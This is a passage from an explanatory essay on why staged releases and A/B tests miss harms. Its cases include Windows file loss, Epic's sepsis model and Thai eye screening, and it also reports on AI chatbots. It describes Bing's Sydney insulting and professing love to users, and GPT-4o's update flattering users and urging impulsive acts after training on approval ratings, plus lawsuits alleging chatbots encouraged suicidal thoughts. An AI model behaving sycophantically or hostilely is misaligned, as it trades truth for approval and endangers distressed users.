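Comparison with a control group can fail too. Google warns that a faulty canary can damage the control through systems the two share, making both worse, and therefore advises checking metrics against absolute limits as well as against the control. Harm can also pass between users, as when someone in the canary group uses a new feature to harass someone in the control group and the complaint comes from the control group.

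Measures of how much people use or like a product can miss harm, since people can enjoy something that harms them. OpenAI's troubled 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, did well in an A/B test. For many harms, a developer has to rely on what people report.

### Lost files in Windows 10

In October 2018 Microsoft released an update to Windows 10, at first only to people who clicked "check for updates". It stopped the release after two days because some of them had lost files. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) put the file losses at 0.01% of installations.

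The fault affected people with an unusual folder setting. Windows lets users redirect a standard folder such as Documents to another place, for example a second drive. The old folder remains, and some people still had files in it. After the previous update, users with redirected folders had complained about extra, empty copies, so Microsoft wrote code to remove them. In combination with another change, that code also deleted old folders that still contained files. Some affected users may not have known their folders were redirected, because an early version of Microsoft's OneDrive storage service did it when they turned on automatic saving.

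The early cohort was easily large enough to reveal this. *Safe Velocity* gives the number of Windows Insiders as over a million, so at a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 100 of them would have lost files. Some did, and reported it months before the release. According to Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped* (2018), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, Microsoft's engineers saw these reports but mistook the problem for a harmless one with exactly the same symptom. For two years, a few people a month had complained that an update had deleted their files. When Microsoft first investigated those complaints, it found that Windows had logged some users into a temporary account, and that their files were safe in their usual one. It had already added a message to explain this.

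A more representative cohort would have made no difference, because the warning had already arrived. Asking each person to log in to their usual account and look again would have separated the two problems.

Microsoft then let Insiders rate how serious a problem was, though Windows Central expected many of them to exaggerate. The ratings should help engineers notice a rare, serious fault among hundreds of minor complaints. But they would not have helped engineers tell these two bugs apart, because someone who wrongly believes their files are gone will also choose the highest rating.

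The update returned on 13 November 2018 in a slower rollout than the previous one. Microsoft said it would now withhold the update from any computer with a known problem, even if the owner asked for it, and promised a public page on the status of updates (Microsoft, *Resuming the rollout of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update*, 2018).

Microsoft was already choosing many of the first computers to get Windows 10 updates by predicting which would have the least trouble. Microsoft's *AI powers Windows 10 April 2018 Update rollout* (2018) describes a machine-learning model that learned from computers that had updated smoothly and picked similar ones. In *Using machine learning to improve the Windows 10 update experience*, Ramesh and Stephenson (2019) explain how Microsoft developed the method further. According to their figures, as relayed by MacSurfer's *Microsoft*, the chosen computers had half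 as many crashes in the core of the operating system and fewer than half as many automatic uninstalls.

These computers are the equivalent of healthy volunteers. Holding the update back from computers with known problems protects some of the others, but only from problems Microsoft already knows about. There could be many others, because Microsoft's *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) reports 16 million combinations of hardware and drivers among 700 million devices. That is an average of about 44 devices per combination, so even a random 1% of all devices would leave most combinations untested.

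### Sydney in India and the Bing preview

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited set of users. Within days the chatbot told a New York Times columnist, Kevin Roose, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Sydney was Microsoft's old code name for a chat feature it had been testing in India since late 2020.

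On 23 November 2022, more than two months before the preview, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Sydney had also told the user "I do not need or want your feedback" (Willison, 2023, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*). A support worker answered that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing. Another user wanted Microsoft to remove the chatbot or fix it completely (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, at first said that the tests had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

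A forum thread can't show how often this happened, and Mollman notes that Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine. The model may also have changed, since Microsoft said the Indian tests began with earlier models. But the replies closely resembled those that preview users got in February, so the pilot seems to have produced a useful warning. Microsoft failed to pass this warning from the support forum to the people building the product. A pilot far from the main development team needs someone whose job is to read the complaints and pass them to that team.

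The preview had testers in more than 169 countries. After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of ratings for the chatbot's answers were positive. It also warned that the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions, but said most people would never see this. Some people had chatted for two hours, and some used the chatbot for entertainment, a use Microsoft had not fully expected for a search tool.

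Long conversations were too rare to have much effect on an average. In a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages (about 25 questions and 25 replies). If half of those had turned hostile and no others had, the share of conversations that went well would have fallen by half a percentage point.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* said that the team had learned more from real users in two weeks than from several months in the lab. The limits of lab testing are a plausible excuse for missing the unexpected uses but a weaker one for missing the problems with long conversations, because one employee can ask a chatbot 50 questions in an afternoon, and people outside the lab had already complained.

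Microsoft responded by limiting users to five questions per session and 50 a day. It soon raised the limits to six and 60 (*The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*), and by 8 March they had reached ten and 120 (Digital Trends, 2023). In effect, Microsoft was now expanding the length of conversations in stages, as well as the number of users. While engineers worked on the problem, the limits restricted the long conversations in which it appeared, though they also cut short harmless chats.

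By 2024 Microsoft had made gradual release part of its general method for AI products. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) recommends a controlled release to a limited number of users, followed by further phases. A later edition describes how, before a phased release of Copilot Health, a service that answers health questions, the company asked more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with ordinary users, to judge whether it was clear, helpful and safe. Phased release alone would not have prevented the failure with Sydney, which Microsoft had already tested on a limited group in India. Asking people directly for their judgement makes it less likely that a warning will go unread on a forum.

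## Harms of chatbots that appeared after wide release

ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and its first users were a poor sample of the people who use it now. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracks consumer accounts until July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Early users were disproportionately male. According to Gizmodo, people with typically masculine first names made up about 80% of users in 2022 and 48% in June 2025. OpenAI doesn't record users' gender, so the researchers used first names and excluded ambiguous ones. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total to more than 70%. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that by May 2025 ChatGPT was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

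The user base has kept changing since. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), and user numbers have grown fastest in Africa and Asia. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) shows that people under 35 still sent most messages in the first quarter of 2026, but older users were gaining share. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from users over 35 rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). These ages are self-reported, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, so it omits most use through employers.

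Even a perfect random sample of ChatGPT's users in 2022 would therefore have been unrepresentative of its users in 2026. It would have been mostly men and would have under-represented the places where ChatGPT later grew fastest.

### Few messages, many people

How common personal conversations seem depends on what one counts. Chatterji and colleagues classified only 1.9% of messages as about relationships or personal reflection. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that OpenAI's researchers called this use "fairly small" and contrasted their result with other research that ranks therapy among the main uses of chatbots.

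Surveys that count people give much higher figures. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. A survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social, emotional or personal conversations with AI.

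A use can account for a small share of messages but a large share of users. Suppose 100 people each send a chatbot 50 messages a week, and 30 of those people each send three about their private lives. Personal messages make up 90 of the 5,000, or 1.8%, but 30% of users send them. A developer who looks only at the share of messages could easily decide that personal advice is a niche use and test it lightly.

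After an update to ChatGPT went wrong in 2025, OpenAI said that people had begun using the chatbot for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. The company said this use had not been a primary focus.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and every user had it by the next day. The new version was strikingly sycophantic, meaning it tended to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

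The sycophancy came from the update's training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's data and its use of memory. Each change looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

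Before launch, the update went through four kinds of check:

- Automated tests covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good.
- Expert testers held long conversations with the model. Some said that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions, such as ones about suicide or health.
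- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the update. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used ChatGPT. They seemed to like the new version.

None of OpenAI's checks on the update measured sycophancy specifically, though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A few experts felt uneasy about the update, but its test results were good and the company released it.

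Users soon complained that ChatGPT had become cloying. OpenAI watched the reaction for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B test results look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes try a new model first on volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback. The sycophancy tests and the power to block a launch address the failure most directly. Volunteers' feedback could also help, though volunteers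 differ from most users.

### An unsuitable cohort or a missing measurement?

A more representative cohort would probably have made little difference. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the users in the A/B test were unusual, and a random sample giving the same kind of ratings would probably have liked the update too, because most people enjoy agreement and praise.

The larger fault was OpenAI's choice of measure. A sycophantic model wins approval, so a test based on approval will tend to favour it. OpenAI had also just begun training the model on the same kind of ratings it then used to judge the result, so the A/B test was a weak check on the training.

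A direct measurement would have taken little work. An engineer could write 200 messages in which a user proposes something foolish, such as lending their savings to a stranger, and count the approving replies from each version of the model. If the old version gave 20 and the new one 90, the problem would be obvious before any user tried the new version.

The failure was also partly due to OpenAI's decision to give more weight to the ratings than to the expert testers' unease. Those testers had noticed something, as had the Windows testers who lost files and the user in India who encountered Sydney. For ordinary users, the missing measurement and OpenAI's decision are mostly to blame. For people in a mental health crisis, the small size of the A/B test could also have mattered.

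### Rare users in a large test

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. People with psychosis lose touch with reality, for example by believing that strangers are inserting thoughts into their heads. Mania is a state of extreme energy and poor judgement. The last column applies OpenAI's rates to a hypothetical test of 100,000 similar users.

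| Sign | Share of users in a given week | Expected number among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150 |

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in 2025, so the small percentages in the first two rows correspond to roughly 490,000 and just over a million people a week. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs.

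OpenAI could learn almost nothing about them from an average rating. The first two groups contain at most 220 of the 100,000 test users. If 80% of all users were satisfied with the old version, and the update turned all 220 from satisfied to dissatisfied, satisfaction would fall by 0.22 percentage points. A company would need about 530,000 users in each arm of the test to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, by the usual formula for A/B tests. If the update also pleased an extra 1% of everyone else, the average would rise, as in the fasting app's A/B test. Even this example is optimistic, because a person whose delusion the model endorses may well press thumbs-up.

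Yet 100,000 users would be plenty if the company counted those who show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an update doubles their number, from 70 in the group with the old version to 140 in the group with the new one. Chance alone would typically make two such groups differ by about 12, so a difference of 70 would stand out.

### Why distress is hard to count

That calculation assumes that OpenAI can recognise every case, but the company warns that it can't, and that small differences in method can change its estimates considerably. The automated systems it uses to find these conversations miss many people if they flag only the clearest cases, and include many who are well if they flag more. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

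How easily false alarms hide a rise in real cases depends on the false alarm rate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, 70 of whom have such signs, it flags 63 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so 94% of the flagged users are false alarms. If an update doubles the real cases, the number of flagged users rises by only 63. Chance alone would often move that number by 46 or more, so the doubling would be easy to miss. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the doubling would raise the number of flagged users from about 163 to 226, while chance would typically move it by only 18.

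Detectors also miss people who hide their distress or express it in unfamiliar ways. OpenAI's estimates could therefore be too high or too low, and the company expects to revise them. The estimates cover users in late 2025, who may differ from those who received the GPT-4o update in April.

Because real cases are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations it selects as likely to produce bad answers. On more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, the new GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5 model. Scores on emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97%. The test consisted of hard cases, so these scores don't measure how often the earlier model failed distressed users, but they show that a widely used model had a serious weakness that a targeted test could measure.

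The tests depend on what counts as a good answer, which clinicians don't always agree on. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge the models' responses, they agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o on mental health, and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm.

### Does the chatbot cause the distress?

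OpenAI's figures show how many users seem distressed, but not how many would have been well without ChatGPT. For example, a man in a manic episode may talk to a chatbot all night because he can't sleep. He counts as one user in the statistics whether the chatbot makes his episode worse, has no effect, or persuades him to see a doctor.

Surveys have the same problem. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but its researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads people to chatbots, chatbots affect their social lives, or something else explains the link.

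Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

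The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or topics of their choice, so comparisons between these groups are fairly trustworthy. After adjustment for time spent using the chatbot, the group assigned personal matters ended slightly lonelier than the free-choice group, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. On average, participants became a little less lonely over the four weeks and socialised a little less. The season or a holiday could explain both changes, because there was no comparison group that did not use a chatbot.

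The most quoted result is that heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. The researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so lonely people may have chatted longer. The average differences were also tiny. Someone whose daily use was one standard deviation above the mean scored about 0.03 points higher on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.10 points higher on a five-point dependence scale.

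A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), shows that comparing people who chose different ways of using a product can mislead. It used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in almost 400,000 ordinary conversations. Most kinds appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, where the researchers decided who used voice, text conversations were the more emotional. Much of the difference may arise because people who want an intimate chat choose to speak, rather than because voice makes people emotional, though the two studies also counted emotional content in slightly different ways.

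### Who could not enter the trials

The trial's participants were unlikely to include the people at greatest risk. They were American adults, fluent in English, who belonged to an online research panel and were offered $100 to finish. Nearly three-quarters had never used a companion chatbot. Average use was just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 61% were not included in the final analysis. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row, as someone in a crisis easily could.

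Phang and colleagues looked for heavier users in OpenAI's own data, analysing more than 3 million conversations and comparing a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with about 6,000 of its heaviest users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy use was correlated with signs of dependence. The analysis included people the trial had missed, but without random assignment it can't show that the chatbot made them dependent. The classifiers used in the analysis also covered only English.

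A later experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with software on their computers blocking more than 30 services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person. Their working hours, emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change noticeably.

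This is better evidence of cause than the link between heavy use and loneliness, because participants were randomly assigned to give up AI. It is also surprising, since 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. A company that monitored only emotional conversations would miss this effect.

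The entry rules again kept out an important group, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who relies on a chatbot to get through the night would probably refuse, just as few patients who depend on a drug would join a trial that might withdraw it. The experiment therefore measured the effect on people who were willing to go without AI, and it may understate or overstate the effect on the most dependent users.

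### Delusions

Neither trial measured delusions, and both were far too small to study them. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a group of 981 users would contain, on average, fewer than one person with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Researchers would need more than 20,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They also could not easily justify assigning people with psychosis to a chatbot they suspected of making it worse.

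The suspected mechanism is repeated agreement. For example, a woman tells a chatbot that her neighbours are watching her, and it agrees that their behaviour is odd. When she returns with more evidence, it agrees again. A friend would probably grow worried or bored, but a sycophantic chatbot will keep agreeing for as long as she likes. OpenAI said its GPT-4o update validated doubts and reinforced negative emotions, which makes this mechanism plausible. Fang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which chatbots tended to echo users' beliefs even when the facts contradicted those beliefs.

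The Nightly notes reports of people developing harmful ideas after long hours with chatbots. These reports are a good reason to investigate. In an individual case, the saved conversation can show that a chatbot encouraged a false belief, but usually not whether the person would have become ill anyway. A collection of cases can't give a rate of harm, since nobody reports the conversations in which a chatbot calmed someone down.

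### Harms that need time

The GPT-4o update's flattery was visible in a single conversation, but dependence and loss of contact with other people probably take weeks or months to appear. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the gap in daily social contact between the two groups widened over the two weeks. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer also had a larger fall in loneliness when they stopped using it, but their daily minutes of use made no difference.

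Two weeks after the experiment ended, the people who had given up AI for a fortnight were still less lonely than the others, and they felt more competent and more in control of their lives. The differences in competence and control had not been noticeable at the end of the fortnight, so a study that ended then would have missed them. But only 442 of the 625 participants answered the final survey, and the people who had stopped for longer also reported using AI less afterwards.

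*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, a more realistic length of use. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), the study did not support the idea that chatbots cure loneliness. Participants chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment.

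Early tests tend to observe people when they use a chatbot least. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day than they did at first and have tried twice as many kinds of task. A company can include long-standing users in a test of an update, but their experience is with the old version. If the new version encourages dependence slowly, a two-week A/B test will mostly show whether people enjoy it.

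Long conversations are a separate problem because a model's safeguards can weaken over hundreds of messages. Testers can check for this quickly, and could have done so before the Bing preview. OpenAI built a set of long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and estimates that its newer models respond reliably in more than 95% of them.

### People who benefit

Some lonely or distressed people say that chatbots help them, and some studies support this. Fang and colleagues cite several studies in which even short-term use reduced loneliness, and a study of students which suggested that chatbots could help prevent suicide. Many of the American companion users surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center reported comfort, confidence and good advice, although more than a third said that their chatbot agreed with them too much. Of these users, 24% said they would greatly miss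 being able to discuss personal matters with AI (Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*).

Chatbots may also reach people who avoid professional help. The polling company Ipsos BVA surveyed people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, and nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot (Insurance Journal, *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows*, 2026). About half found it easy to talk to a chatbot about mental health and personal issues, compared with 37% for psychologists (Reuters, *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*, 2026). More respondents found it easy to talk to friends and parents than to chatbots.

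These surveys rely on how current users say they feel about a chatbot they chose to use, and people who tried one, felt worse and gave up are less likely to be included. A chatbot could also comfort someone now and still leave them with fewer friends a year later. But the benefits are too plausible to ignore. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, some users protested that they had formed valuable relationships with it, and the company reversed its decision. The protests suggest that withdrawing a chatbot suddenly can also hurt people, though they don't prove that the model was good for them.

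The same chatbot can help one isolated person and harm another. Among people in the two-week experiment who described how giving up AI had affected their social lives, 42% reported an improvement, 42% noticed little or no change, and 9% reported a worse or mixed result. A developer could not identify which users to worry about from an average effect on loneliness, even an accurate one.

### Children and teenagers

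Much of the best evidence leaves out minors. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users under 18, as did OpenAI's 2026 figures on how use grows over time. The MIT and OpenAI trial accepted only adults, so none of this research could show whether a chatbot makes 15-year-olds more dependent than 40-year-olds. The Gallup and Ipsos BVA surveys do include teenagers, but they group them with people in their twenties and measure use and feelings at only one point in time.

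Companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character, raise the greatest concern. Fang and colleagues cite estimates that Character.AI, one of the best-known services, handled 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume, and that people spent around four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. Five-minute daily sessions with adult volunteers represent that kind of use poorly.

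In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Such an order starts an investigation and does not mean the commission has found wrongdoing.

Parents have also sued chatbot companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, alleging that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots and that the company had failed to protect him. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the claims are true and decides only whether they would justify a remedy, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused his death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August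 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

Lawsuits can reveal private conversations, which makes them valuable evidence of how a chatbot behaved with a particular child. But they involve only the worst outcomes, so they don't show how often chatbots harm or help other teenagers. In November 2025, without waiting for a verdict or a better estimate of how common these effects were, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, years after first letting minors use them.

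## AI in clinics, in other languages and on public roads

A chatbot that does most adults no harm may put a lonely 15-year-old at risk. Other harms depend as much on the setting as on the person. An AI system can diagnose a patient correctly in one clinic and give the same patient no diagnosis in another. A driverless car that drives well on city streets may drive into a construction site on a freeway.

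### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and, if untreated, cause blindness. Google built a deep-learning system to detect this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) describes a test of the system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. These came from the right country and the right patients, but the researchers used only images clear enough to grade.

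When the system reached working clinics, many of the photographs were worse. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The nurses took the photographs, often in poor light and while screening dozens of patients an hour. Google had designed the system to reject unclear images rather than give unreliable results, and according to MIT Technology Review it rejected more than a fifth of all images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. The system also sent each image over the internet for processing. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that slow connections had let her screen only ten in the first two hours.

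The testing left out the conditions in which clinics would use the system. A week of testing in a dim clinic with a slow connection would have revealed problems that a larger sample of clear images from the same patients could not.

The harm was mostly indirect. A patient whose image is rejected and who can't make the second trip may go blind from a disease that treatment could have slowed. The old system also had delays, since nurses emailed batches of normal-looking photographs to a specialist and typically waited one to two weeks for an answer.

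After seeing the problem, Google changed the procedure so that specialists would review unclear images and a rejected image would no longer lead automatically to a referral, according to its *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

A larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), analysed results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected 91% of cases that threatened sight, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked its work, and both correctly cleared about 95% of people without such disease. The system therefore diagnosed accurately outside the laboratory, but image quality was still a problem. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the share of rejected images at between 8% and 39%.

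A high detection rate is of little use to patients whose images the system can't read. Suppose 100 patients have sight-threatening disease and the system rejects the images of 20 of them. If it detects 91% of the rest, about 73 people learn the same day that they need treatment. What happens to the other 20 depends on the specialist's workload, the available transport and whether they can afford to miss another day's work. The study also left out people whose eyes the nurses could not photograph.

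### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can quickly shut down a patient's organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

A common measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

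At the alert level studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but staff had to deal with almost 7,000 alerts to get that benefit.

Much of the gap came from how Epic had measured success. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from hospital bills, which vary between departments, and dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A doctor might suspect sepsis and order blood tests at noon, then give antibiotics at two. A model that raises its score at one in response to the blood tests would appear to have predicted the illness an hour early, even though the doctor already suspected it. The Michigan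 team counted only scores from before staff had intervened.

University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model also did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Very sick patients already have many of the signs that the model looks for. Epic's model therefore did poorly because of a faulty measurement and, in some hospitals, a different mix of patients. *External Validation* measured predictions rather than deaths, and doctors could still recognise sepsis without an alert, so the paper doesn't show that anyone died because of the model.

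Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports on its live use in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. It beat the first version at all four, but its results varied widely. The alert score in the table is the one that catches 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

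| Health system | AUC | Alert score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's alert score of 37, it would have missed more of its sepsis cases. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's trial, even a careful one, to choose its own alert score. The two weakest results came from large specialist hospitals with very sick patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues also looked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major ones beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group, so checking only demographic groups would have missed the most important variation, which was between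 hospitals.

The last column of the table shows a gap in coverage. In the first hour, the model's scores are unreliable for patients who have not yet had a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients were among the earliest to fall ill. At Michigan, 70% of cases remained after the exclusion, and the model caught 60% of them, or about 42% of all cases.

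False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that will begin within 12 hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not test whether the new version saves lives. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results.

### When members of the public ask for medical advice

In the Thai clinics and the American hospitals, trained staff used the AI system on the patient's behalf. People who ask a chatbot about a headache have to describe their symptoms and interpret the answer themselves.

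Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a person with symptoms, and 1,298 British adults imagined being that person. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use. Most of the control group used a search engine.

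When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and were less likely to name a relevant condition.

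The conversations help explain the loss of some 60 percentage points. Many participants left out important symptoms, much as patients do with doctors. The models also sometimes gave very different answers to similar descriptions. Two people described the signs of bleeding around the brain in nearly the same words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but they often mentioned wrong ones too, and people had no good way to choose between them.

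Having a second language model play the patient did not reliably reveal such problems when Bean and colleagues tried it. The simulated patients got about 60% right on both tasks. That was closer to the human results than the test of the model alone, but still much too high for naming conditions. Their results also did not predict which scenarios would give real people trouble. Simulated patients probably describe symptoms more fully and read the replies more patiently than a worried person does.

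Early tests of these models, such as medical exam questions, supplied all the relevant facts in one organized paragraph, whereas members of the public leave some out and give the rest in any order. Like the poor lighting in the Thai clinics, this is a difference in conditions of use, and a demographically representative set of exam questions would not have revealed it.

The experiment shows a lack of benefit more clearly than harm. People with a chatbot did about as well at choosing what to do as people without one. Nobody in the study was ill, so nobody could come to harm, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse than a volunteer reading a script. Developers have since replaced all three models, and newer ones may ask better questions. A developer would have to repeat the test with people to find out, because even a large gain in the model's own score might not improve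 its users' results.

### Less common languages

When safety training in English does not carry over to another language, the problem is more serious than clumsy writing. A model that writes clumsy Zulu is less useful to Zulu speakers than to English speakers, but the clumsiness isn't dangerous.

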